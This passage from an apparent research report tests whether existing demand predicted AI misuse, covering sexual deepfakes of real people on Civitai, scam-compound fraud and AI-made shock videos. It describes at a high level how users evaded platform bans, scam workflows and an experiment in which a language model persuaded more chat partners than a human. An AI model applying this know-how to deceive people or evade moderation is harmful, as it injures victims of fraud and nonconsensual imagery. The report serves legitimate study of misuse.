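Civitai's rules are a better explanation. For most of this period the site allowed depictions of real people only if they were safe for work, and its policy applied to what users displayed there. Someone who wanted a fake nude of an actress could post a bounty for a LoRA of her, illustrate it with ordinary photographs and download the winning file. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how members of online groups that Maiberg followed for the news site 404 Media then combined a LoRA of a real person with one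 for a sex act, made the images on their own or rented computers, and posted them elsewhere. Mentioning these plans in the bounty would have put the request at risk and gained the requester nothing.

The labelling also lowered the count. GPT-4.1 refused to process highly explicit images, so it received only the titles and descriptions of bounties that had them and would have missed anyone pictured but not named. Where the example images were harmless, the label for a real person took priority over the label for explicit content, so a request for an actress that mentioned nudity only in its text would have counted as safe.

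The number of requesters who wanted sexual images therefore lies between 24 and 323, and the bounties alone can't narrow it much. The predominance of women in the bounties suggests sexual intent, but Wagner and Cetinic estimate that women outnumber men about six to one in Civitai's images generally. The tags on finished models are more informative. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that 14.5% of the models Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy", while only 0.2% were tagged "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". That is roughly what one would expect if uploaders were hinting at a use they could not advertise.

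Civitai prohibited all bounties for real people in August 2024, but they continued to appear. Before the ban, the site was supposed to warn users on the pages for these bounties that only work-safe images were acceptable, but 10 of the 24 explicit requests had no such notice. Requests for private people also got through. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported one in November 2023 for someone with no significant public presence online. In another case, users questioned the ethics of a request and the poster replied that the woman in the photos was his wife, which nobody on the site could verify.

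Requests for something a platform forbids come only from people willing to break the rule in public, so a forecaster should treat the number of requests as a minimum estimate of demand. The forecaster should then look at requests for the closest thing the rules allow, which on Civitai was a LoRA of a named woman, requested without a stated purpose.

### Few requesters, many downloads

The most active fifth of requesters posted about half of the bounties, with shares of 49% for explicit requests, 53% for the others and 56% for those depicting real people. The last group had only 323 requests, so the differences between these shares could be due to chance. The concentration matters for forecasting because a few enthusiasts posting more often can produce the same rise in requests as many newcomers. Counting distinct requesters each month would help distinguish the two.

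Downloads show much wider interest than paid requests do. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 models of real people that they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic instead used Civitai's own flag for real people and counted 33,804 add-on files depicting about 16,000 named individuals. The two counts largely overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

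There were more than 100 finished models of real people for every bounty that requested one. Makers seem to have needed little encouragement from buyers, since tips for all the celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. One user uploaded 975 of these models, and almost half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one.

Requests were rare partly because the catalogue was so large. Anyone who wanted images of a famous actress could download an existing file instead of posting a bounty. Bounties would therefore understate demand for the most popular targets even if everyone were candid about what they wanted. Downloads come closer to measuring total demand, but one person may download dozens of files, and a single file may be used to make thousands of images or none.

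The timing of growth is also hard to predict from requests. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model that people could download and adapt. Civitai also banned bounties for real people that month, but a few hundred requests over 15 months were too few for their displacement to explain the jump. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai imitated real people. The demand had been visible for years, but only someone following the technology could have guessed when a better tool would arrive.

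### The ban of May 2025

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped creators in April 2025 from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still cut the site off in May. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, whatever their rating. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Civitai cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the European Union's AI Act, but also said the change was a condition for continuing talks with new payment partners.

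Immediately after the ban, members of a Telegram channel for sexual fakes complained that models had already gone, and Maiberg quotes one prolific maker who said the removals had affected him. Volunteers had begun copying models before the announcement, but one of them said that many thousands could no longer be saved.

Two months later the volunteers had recovered part of the collection. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users had uploaded over 5,000 of them again to Hugging Face. Uploaders gave the copies names such as "Test model", and a separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new address. The reporter traced about a tenth of the deleted models, but copies of others may exist in places he did not search. Other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which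 in July announced its own "temporary" restrictions on celebrity and pornographic models, again because of payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) has the broadest data on where models went, based on a search of eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for uses, mostly sexual, that the sites prohibit or restrict. Large-scale copying began on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, when a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site with no published content policy. In May 2026, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through that archive. New uploads to Civitai barely changed after the rules were tightened, falling from 451 in April 2025 to 446 the next month.

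Only 935 of the 23,947 models in this study imitated real people, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The ban probably reduced the number that people could easily find, but the two figures exaggerate the fall because Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify". That search would miss a LoRA named after an actress or one named "Test model".

Much less is known about the requests. Ghosh and colleagues still saw bounties for real people on Civitai when they wrote their paper in 2026, but their count ends four months before the ban. Some paid requests are made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found a group of linked models whose descriptions pointed to an online order form, with prices for 649 characters and art styles, and to a list of 914 completed commissions. The commissions were mostly for pornography and fictional characters, and a count of bounties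 would include none of them.

Models of real people also remained in use. Cui and colleagues found 4chan users sharing 1,451 explicit models in early 2026, of which 864 imitated specific people, nearly all of them famous women. The ban affected private individuals less, because newer tools can depict them without a LoRA.

### A forecast from January 2025

The 4chan material from early 2026 offers a rough check on what a forecaster could have predicted about sexual fakes from the bounty data in January 2025. The forecaster would have expected famous women to remain targets, and they did. Video would also have seemed likely to spread, since 69% of the bounties for videos were explicit, a higher share than for images or LoRAs. Video did become common on the 4chan board.

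The forecaster would have been badly wrong about how often people request images of private individuals. Most of the people named in Civitai's bounties had a public career, while most requests on 4chan were for non-celebrities. As with the celebrity videos on MrDeepFakes, the way the site works could explain this even if what people want hasn't changed. A bounty costs money and stays on a public page under the requester's username, whereas a 4chan post is free and anonymous.

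Bounties would also not have shown the scale of the misuse. Grok's users made vast numbers of sexualized images without posting a request for someone else to fill. Some of them might have paid $6 for such an image and others would never have thought of asking, but the bounty data cannot show how many people were in each group. Download counts would have helped a little, since they include people who wanted something but never requested it. Neither record would include a pupil who used a nudify app on his phone.

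## Scams and impersonation fraud

The demand in fraud comes from offenders. Victims do not seek out scams, so their searches cannot reveal demand the way searches and requests did for fake nudes. Offenders buy stolen data, lists of phone numbers, fake identities, scripts, translation and ready-made websites, and they pay people to hold the conversations with victims. A forecaster has to work out which of these inputs offenders were short of before late 2022.

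Unlike fake nudes, fraud also has an official count of losses from well before generative AI. The count is flawed, but it allows a numerical backtest.

### From the first message to the laundered money

Some of the costliest scams combine friendship or romance with a fake investment. The FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report* calls this "pig butchering", a name that refers to fattening the victim's account before emptying it. Many researchers find the name dehumanising and prefer "romance baiting". For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal companies house and control their workers. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking victims who defrauded others under threat of violence.

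The scam starts with a profile on a dating site or with mass messages, such as texts that seem to have reached a wrong number. Workers use the first conversations to learn each target's job, family situation and investing experience, and they drop anyone who seems unlikely to pay. AI makes this step cheaper because it can write and translate varied messages in bulk.

The worker then chats with the target every day for weeks or months. He or she follows a playbook and plays an invented character, often rich and self-made. One survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue. AI could save more labour at this stage of the scam than at any other, and it can also supply photographs and a false face for the rare video call.

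Once the victim trusts the character, a senior operator takes over and steers them to a fake investment platform. It displays invented profits and sometimes pays out a small withdrawal, so the victim invests more. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, scammers charge victims taxes and fees when they try to withdraw their money, and then disappear. AI saves little on the platform itself. One insider had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. AI also does little for the launderers, who need accounts and accomplices to move the money.

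In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the opening messages and the long chats. If they also made up 87% of the costs and AI cut this part by 99%, the formula used earlier would give about 2.7 times as many scams, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. But their share of the costs is probably smaller, because compounds pay coerced workers little or nothing, while managers, launderers and corrupt officials presumably expect much more. If the chat workers accounted for only 20% of the costs, the same 99% cut would increase the number of scams by about 12%.

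AI could also change whom offenders pursue. Gressel and colleagues found that operators screen people strictly because the long chats take so much labour. If AI did the chatting, people with modest savings would be worth pursuing too. The number of victims should then rise faster than total losses.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 2022

In 2021, people filed 847,376 complaints with the FBI and reported losses of $6.9 billion. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that consumers reported more than $6 billion in fraud losses in 2021. The two figures overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

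In 2021, 24,299 victims of romance scams reported losing $956 million to the FBI's count. About 4,325 of them had also been pressured into investments and cryptocurrency, and they lost more than $429 million. These 18% of victims accounted for 45% of the losses, at about $99,000 each, compared with about $26,000 each for the others. Offenders therefore had a strong incentive to move towards fake investments, regardless of developments in AI.

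Offenders could already buy or rent much of what they needed. LabHost sold subscriptions to phishing pages from 2021 until 2024, when London's Metropolitan Police helped shut it down. Pig butchering scams also seem to have depended on people turning up for work. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presents data from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells tools for doing so. Since about 2022, income from these scams has dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven takes this as evidence that the people involved are in East and Southeast Asia.

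Cryptocurrency prices had collapsed by mid-2022, and Fortune (2022) reported that scams had been less effective than in the previous year. The biggest scam of January to July 2022 took $273 million, 24% of what the biggest had taken in the same months of 2021. A forecaster who gave much weight to those seven months would have predicted a decline in scams.

### Extrapolating the FBI's losses

The FBI reported losses of $1.4 billion in 2017, $2.7 billion in 2018, $3.5 billion in 2019, $4.2 billion in 2020 and $6.9 billion in 2021. The simplest extrapolation assumes that losses keep growing at the same average rate:

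(6.9 / 1.4)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 49% a year

The result depends heavily on the starting year and the kind of growth assumed. Starting from 2018 gives growth of 37% a year. A cautious forecaster might have assumed that losses would keep rising by about $1.4 billion a year, the average increase from 2017 to 2021. The table compares all three forecasts with the losses people later reported to the FBI, in billions of dollars.

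| Year | Reported | 49% a year | 37% a year | $1.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 34.0 | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The 49% forecast was almost exactly right for 2022 but was too high after that, and by 2025 reported losses were 39% below it. The 37% forecast stayed within about 9% of reported losses until 2024 and was about 15% too high in 2025. The forecast with constant dollar increases was far too low.

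Reported losses grew by 49% in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. They grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Growth was fastest before ChatGPT was available, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI caused a surge in fraud.

This does not show that AI had no effect. Growth rates usually fall as a total gets larger, and the baseline includes 2020, when the pandemic moved much of life online and complaints jumped by 69%. Without AI, growth might have slowed even more. We also can't separate AI's effect on the rates from that of other changes, such as cryptocurrency prices and policing. Policing is unlikely to explain much of the gap, though. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, in which agents warn victims of ongoing investment scams, has reduced potential losses by just over $500 million since 2024, while the 49% forecast was too high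 by $13 billion in 2025 alone.

### Changes in what people report

Changes in reporting make the comparison harder to interpret. From 2017 to 2021, complaints nearly tripled and the average loss per complaint rose from about $4,600 to $8,100. From 2021 to 2025, complaints rose by only 19%, while the average loss rose to $20,699. So total losses grew mainly because of more complaints before generative AI and larger losses per complaint afterwards. ASIS International's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years* shows this pattern beginning in 2022, when complaints fell by 5% but losses rose. The FTC likewise attributes its rising totals largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

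Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gives $19,372 as the average loss per victim in 2024, but the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* shows that only 256,256 of 859,532 complaints involved a loss, and the average among those was about $65,000.

Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and it estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. At that upper figure, consumers reported about 6% of their losses. If the share rose to 9%, reported losses would grow by half even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

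Counts for a single crime type also depend on how the FBI sorts complaints. Each complaint is assigned only one type, so an investment scam that begins with a romance can be counted as either investment fraud or romance fraud. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, but phishing complaints overall fell from 300,497 in 2022 to 193,407 in 2024. A change in how the FBI sorts complaints is a more likely explanation than a sudden eightfold rise confined to older people. Totals for all crimes are therefore safer to extrapolate than totals for one type.

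### How much of the fraud involves AI

The FBI first reported a count of AI-related complaints for 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. That leaves out victims who didn't realise AI had written to them, and the FBI thinks there are many. It also includes people who mention AI for other reasons, for example because they were sold a fake AI trading program. Such pitches are common enough that the FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI could make for customers. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

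Blockchain records include payments that scam victims never report, and investigators can see those sent to accounts they have linked to scammers. According to Burns Koven, scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the five years to 2025. Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it linked more accounts to scams. The first estimate for a year is always low, and ForkLog (2026) reports that Chainalysis raised its total for 2024 from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Scammers' income rose by about 40% in 2025, whether one compares the first estimates or the later ones.

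That is a large increase, but it followed several years in which income stayed high without an obvious surge. If language models had transformed the business in 2023, income should have surged earlier. However, Chainalysis probably misses a lot of scam income. People who mentioned cryptocurrency in complaints to the FBI reported $11.4 billion in losses for 2025, which would be two thirds of Chainalysis's worldwide estimate.

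Burns Koven also found that scams that had paid Chinese-language AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for scams with no visible payments to them. She concludes that AI helps scammers reach more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further and argues that the need for trained staff had limited the number of victims until generative AI removed that limit.

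The comparison can't support either conclusion, because large operations buy more of everything. According to the same testimony, scams using phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those using social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times as effective. It is implausible that a kit multiplies a scammer's income by 688, so these ratios mostly reflect big scammers buying more tools, and the ratio of 4.5 for AI probably does too. A better test would compare the same operations before and after their first purchase from an AI vendor.

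If chatting with victims becomes cheaper, scams should have more victims with smaller losses each, but the evidence for this is mixed. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. This is consistent with offenders pursuing less promising targets, though warnings from Operation Level Up could also have stopped some victims earlier. In Chainalysis's data, however, the average loss per victim rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to ForkLog.

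### Chatbots in the compounds and in experiments

The interviews are better evidence than the payment data of how scammers use AI. Gressel and colleagues report that language models are already widespread in scam organisations, and that technical teams build translation systems and deepfake tools. The compounds still employ large numbers of people to chat with victims, so AI seems so far to have changed these workers' jobs more than it has replaced them. The change is mostly substitution, with software taking over from translators and hand-written scripts. The study recruited its interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they may not be typical of the industry.

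The researchers tested whether AI could replace the workers by having 22 people chat for a week with two partners, a human operator and a language model set up to text like a person. The participants believed that both were human. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The sample was small, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The experiment covered only a week of building trust, whereas real scams take weeks or months and end with a demand for savings. It is still evidence against the idea that victims would notice the difference. Commercial filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, in which each message looks harmless even though the conversation leads to harm.

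*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding and colleagues, compared phishing emails in a controlled study of 101 participants. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails that human experts tailored to each person got 54%. Emails that AI researched and wrote on its own also got 54%, so an offender using AI no longer needs an expert to get the same click rate.

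Whether that matters depends on how many offenders wanted to send tailored emails but could not afford the labour. Writing the emails probably did not limit ordinary phishing. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 323,972 in 2021 to 191,561 in 2025, though the category changed over that period, and phishing accounted for about 1% of reported losses in 2025.

In one large recent campaign, many Americans received texts about an unpaid road toll, supposedly from E-ZPass. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) attributes most of them to a criminal network with Chinese backing. The network bought Lighthouse, a kit sold on Telegram with hundreds of templates for fake websites. According to Burns Koven, Lighthouse users set up about 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days. Sending so many messages was already cheap, but making money from them was harder. In 2024 the FBI received 59,271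 complaints about toll scams, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint. Some victims may have lost money later, after handing over their card details.

### Cloned voices and video calls

Offenders were already using AI to impersonate people before late 2022. The FBI described a version of business email compromise, the fraud in which offenders pose as a company's executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The offender took over an executive's email account and invited employees to an online meeting, where they saw a still picture of the executive, sometimes with deepfake audio. The offender claimed the sound or video wasn't working properly, so the fake did not have to be convincing, and then told the employees to wire money.

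Better fakes can therefore help scammers, and some thefts have been very large. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. But reported losses from business email compromise as a whole grew only 27%, from nearly $2.4 billion in 2021 to about $3 billion in 2025, while total losses reported to the FBI tripled. In 2025 the FBI linked 135 business email compromise complaints, with losses of about $30 million, to AI. The Arup theft was nearly as large, so one more case of that size could almost double a year's figure, and forecasters can infer little from a rise or fall in it.

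Offenders have long phoned older people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, and the FBI described this scam in its 2021 report without mentioning cloned voices. People reported losing $2.7 million to such emergency scams in 2024, in 357 complaints, and slightly over $5 million in 2025 to those in which the FBI suspected AI. These losses are small given how much attention voice cloning receives. Many victims may be too ashamed to report, but the same is true of romance scams, which cost reported victims $929 million. Even with a cloned voice, the offender still has to get cash quickly from someone who may call the real grandchild, which limits the scam.

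Reported losses to impersonation in general have grown less than reported losses to fraud overall. The FTC (2026) found that reported losses to imposters nearly tripled from 2020 to 2025, reaching $3.5 billion. All reported fraud losses rose by nearly 430% over the same period, according to its testimony. Chainalysis measured a 1,400% rise in impersonation scams in 2025, but only for payments in cryptocurrency, and it did not say how small the starting figure was.

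Criminals certainly buy deepfakes. Burns Koven describes vendors on Telegram who sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, and marketplaces called guarantee services that hold the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The same markets offer lists of potential victims, web hosting, social media accounts and money laundering. After American authorities cut Huione, one of the largest, off from the US financial system, its vendors moved to other platforms. The early survey of deepfake sellers discussed in the introduction largely missed such channels, but a forecaster who followed the scam compounds would have searched for sellers in Chinese.

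### Forecasts of AI-driven losses

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services published the best-known forecast from this period, *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking* (2024). It predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The FBI's total for 2023 was close to Deloitte's, at $12.5 billion, so the FBI's annual totals are a fair way to check the forecast.

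If losses grew at a steady rate from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, they would have been about $22 billion in 2025. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI that year, about 6% less. The forecast looks good so far, but losses grew by 26% in 2025 and would have to grow by 38% in each of the next two years to reach $40 billion.

The success of Deloitte's forecast is little evidence about AI's effect on fraud losses. Someone who extended the trend from 2018 to 2021 without knowing about generative AI would have predicted about $45 billion for 2027, more than Deloitte did. A forecast's success can support its explanation only if the forecast differs from the existing trend. Deloitte's estimate would have been more informative if it had separated the losses expected without AI from those AI would add.

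Expert opinion has the same weakness. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, eight to ten in each of five fields, including scams. The participants thought generative AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks and lowers the barrier to entry. They see cases that never reach official statistics, and they may well be right about individual attacks. But more attacks do not necessarily mean more money stolen, as the toll texts show.

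The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a procedure that could produce more specific forecasts. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes choosing types of crime, looking for the critical stages where AI could make criminals more successful, and testing models on tasks from those stages. Because this procedure starts from what AI might add, the institute would also need to estimate how much each stage already limits offenders.

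### Kinds of scam, volume and methods

Demand predicted the kinds of scam well, mostly because they changed so little. Fake investments, fake bosses, fake romances and fake officials were all established by 2021. But their order of importance changed. Business email compromise fell from about a third of the losses reported to the FBI in 2021 to 15% in 2025, when investment fraud made up 41%. There was a strong hint of this shift in 2021, when romance scam victims lost nearly four times as much if cryptocurrency investments were involved. A forecaster who only ranked the categories by size would have missed that hint.

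A forecast based on existing demand would have given the right direction for the volume of fraud, but a very wide range. Depending on the method, a forecaster in 2022 would have predicted losses of between $12 billion and $34 billion for 2025, and the reported figure was in the middle of that range. A forecast based on AI capabilities would probably have been less accurate, because someone impressed by cloned voices and fluent machine-written emails in mid-2022 would have expected phishing and impersonation to grow fastest, and investment fraud grew faster than either. Still, the evidence on volume is too poor to rule out that AI now causes billions of dollars a year in additional losses, since victims cannot tell whether AI was used and no one can observe the same year without it.

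Demand was most useful for predicting methods. The compounds spent most of their labour on conversation, often in languages their workers did not speak well, and they used language models for that work. The FBI had already described fake audio of executives. A forecaster could not have used either fact to predict how soon software would be able to run a long conversation unaided. Scam income falls during Chinese New Year, when workers take time off. If it stops falling during the holiday, that would be a sign that software is handling more of the conversations and offenders no longer need so many people.

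## Shock content

Shock content is media that appeals to people because it is violent, disgusting, frightening or taboo. Viewers mostly see it for free, while platforms earn money from advertisers and several share that money with the people who post. Evidence of existing demand is therefore mostly views, clicks and survey answers.

Most shock content is not misuse. Horror films and crime dramas are legal and popular. Shock content becomes misuse when it deceives people about real events, reaches children, depicts real victims or breaks the rules of the platform that carries it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that people have used AI to depict murdered children narrating their own deaths as true-crime entertainment. This wrongs the families even if every viewer knows the voice is fake. Platform rules are the least reliable of these tests, because companies apply them unevenly.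 Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, reported that Meta first said AI videos on Facebook of coaches abusing young athletes did not violate its standards, then changed its mind when she followed up.

### Who watched real violence

In August 2014, ISIS released a video of the beheading of the American journalist James Foley. LiveLeak, a site known for footage too gruesome for YouTube, posted it uncensored and had more than three million unique visitors the next day, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture.

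Redmond (2017), in *Who views graphic media and why?*, analysed a survey of 3,341 American adults from spring 2015, weighted to match the population. About 20% said they had watched part of an ISIS beheading video, and another 5% a whole one. According to the University of Kent, 57% of young adults in a British survey had already watched an ISIS video beyond the clips on the news. But that question covered ISIS videos of every kind, and Cottee and Cunliffe, in *Watching ISIS*, describe the survey as a pilot hampered throughout by ethical, legal and practical restrictions. Redmond's total of about 25% is therefore the safer estimate.

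Many people in that quarter had not gone looking for a video. Redmond's team asked respondents to explain in their own words why they had watched. Among those who started a video and stopped, the most common reason was that it was on the news (37%), followed by wanting information (20%) and curiosity (14%). People who watched to the end were more deliberate, with 55% wanting information and 24% curious. About a tenth of this group also said they had seen it on the news, which showed only edited clips, so some of them had probably not seen a full video.

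Older adults, men, unemployed people and those who already feared terrorism were more likely to have watched. The survey included no one under 18.

If viewers mostly wanted information, a fake beheading can attract them only by passing as real, so this evidence points more towards invented news footage than towards openly artificial gore. But Redmond cites an experiment in which people reacted more negatively to violent images when they believed the images were real. Openly fake violence might therefore attract some people who avoid real violence.

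### Morbid curiosity in experiments

Surveys depend on memory and candour, so it helps to observe people's choices. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, showed students in Amsterdam two small pictures for two seconds and let them pick one to see at full size. Some pairs included a neutral picture and a scene of violence or death involving several people, such as a man being beaten up in a subway. Others included a neutral picture and a close-up of an injury or a corpse.

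Across a pilot and three studies, students chose the violent scenes over neutral pictures in 58% to 70% of trials. They chose the close-ups of wounds in 53% of trials in the pilot but only 35% to 43% in the later studies. When the alternative was a pleasant picture, they chose the violent scenes slightly less than half the time. The students had volunteered after a warning about shocking images, so squeamish people may have stayed away. Still, the difference between the two kinds of picture suggests that videos of people hurting other people would attract a larger audience than videos of wounds.

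*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs et al., 2023) measured the appeal of bad news on a much larger scale, using 22,743 trials in which the website Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers between 2013 and 2015. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, a small effect that would take the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Words associated with fear reduced clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

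Upworthy's headlines also got fewer clicks as the site aged. Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new to readers. If shock wears off similarly, producers have to keep changing the format to hold an audience, which makes any particular format hard to predict years ahead.

Two of the best-known gore sites closed before generative AI reached the public. BestGore closed in November 2020 and LiveLeak shut down after 15 years, according to Know Your Meme. A forecaster who tracked only dedicated sites could have mistaken these closures for a loss of interest, although people can stay interested in gore after the sites that host it close.

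### The children's videos of 2017

The closest precedent for AI-made shock content is Elsagate, a scandal over YouTube videos that showed popular children's characters, including Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, in violent, sexual or disgusting situations. The scandal, named after Elsa, became widely known in 2017, but such channels had existed since 2014, according to *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019).

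*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) estimated how common the videos were. The researchers started from search terms and channels that worried users had collected on Reddit, followed YouTube's recommendations, and trained a classifier to recognise videos unsuitable for children aged one to five. It flagged 1.1% of 233,337 videos connected with Elsagate and 0.5% of 154,957 connected with other children's searches. The classifier correctly classified about 84% of hand-labelled videos, so percentages this small are rough.

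They also simulated a toddler who starts from a harmless search such as "Peppa Pig" and clicks on recommendations at random. Within ten clicks, the chance of reaching an unsuitable video was 3.5%. That sounds low for one sitting, but small children watch often. If each session were independent, the chance of meeting at least one such video in 20 sessions would be

1 − (1 − 0.035)^20 ≈ 51%

Real children do not click at random, and YouTube's recommendations adapt to what they watch, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

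YouTube had removed only 20.5% of the disturbing videos that the researchers identified by hand, and those videos had been online for an average of 942 days.

People disagreed about why anyone made the Elsagate videos. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* claims that the videos accustom children to sexual material so that abusers can groom them more easily. Papadamou and colleagues think many uploaders wanted money, because they copied the titles, tags and innocent thumbnails of ordinary children's videos to appear among the recommendations. Profit is the better explanation, since someone paid by the view has a reason to imitate whatever YouTube already recommends.

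For a forecaster in 2022, this was strong evidence that people would mass-produce disturbing cartoons without AI, that very young children would watch them, and that a large platform would leave most of them online for years.

### What people made with AI

Reporters found the most violent material but seldom counted it systematically. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes a channel that opened in June 2025 and used Veo, Google's video generator. Its 27 videos had drawn more than 175,000 views by the time YouTube removed it, after the reporter asked about it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reports that a set of AI videos, including one of migrant boats facing a rocket launcher, reached almost 8.5 million views on TikTok, and that some creators of such videos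 were earning money from the platform. Christian (2026), in *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children*, found many Facebook accounts posting streams of AI clips in which adults beat, burn or cage small children.

Some of the violence is more grotesque than realistic. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) documented TikTok videos of fruit and vegetables maiming one another. In one, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again, and the poster added hashtags that supporters of Islamic State use for propaganda. News outlets then ran headlines saying that such videos cause cognitive decline and violence in children. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* points out that the document behind these headlines was far more tentative.

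Sampling gives a better picture of children's videos. *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a 2026 New York Times investigation by Lajka, reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The reporters played a popular children's channel in a private browser and then scrolled through the recommended short videos for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-made images, though this is not an average across sessions. Most of the clips were nonsensical rather than violent, with extra limbs, warped faces and garbled text. YouTube removed one clip, in which animals change colour after someone chases and injects them, for breaking its child safety rules. Injections were among the scenes Papadamou and colleagues had classed as disturbing in the older cartoons.

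Other AI videos for children are closer to Elsagate. Android Authority, summarising an investigation by Wired, describes channels that put cats, Minions and Thomas the Tank Engine into scenes of body horror.

Fake war news has drawn the largest view counts. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traces a network of 26 channels that used AI-written scripts, synthetic voices and sometimes synthetic newsreaders. Most of their videos summarised real events, but some reported attacks that never happened, including the destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views in total.

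That total overstates the audience for AI-made attacks. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views, and the oldest channel dates from 2007. The researchers think someone may have converted the older channels into content farms in 2025, in which case some of the views may predate the AI videos. They also don't give separate figures for the videos with invented attacks. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes a smaller case in Southeast Asia, where AI video channels reported naval clashes between the Philippines and Malaysia that both navies denied.

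### Appetite, recommendations and payouts

A lasting appetite for violence and disgust could explain these videos, as could recommendation systems that promote them or payout schemes that attract mass producers. All three existed before 2022, so none alone can explain a surge in 2025. The cost of making a video changed most. The older causes can still explain why people used the new tools to make shock videos.

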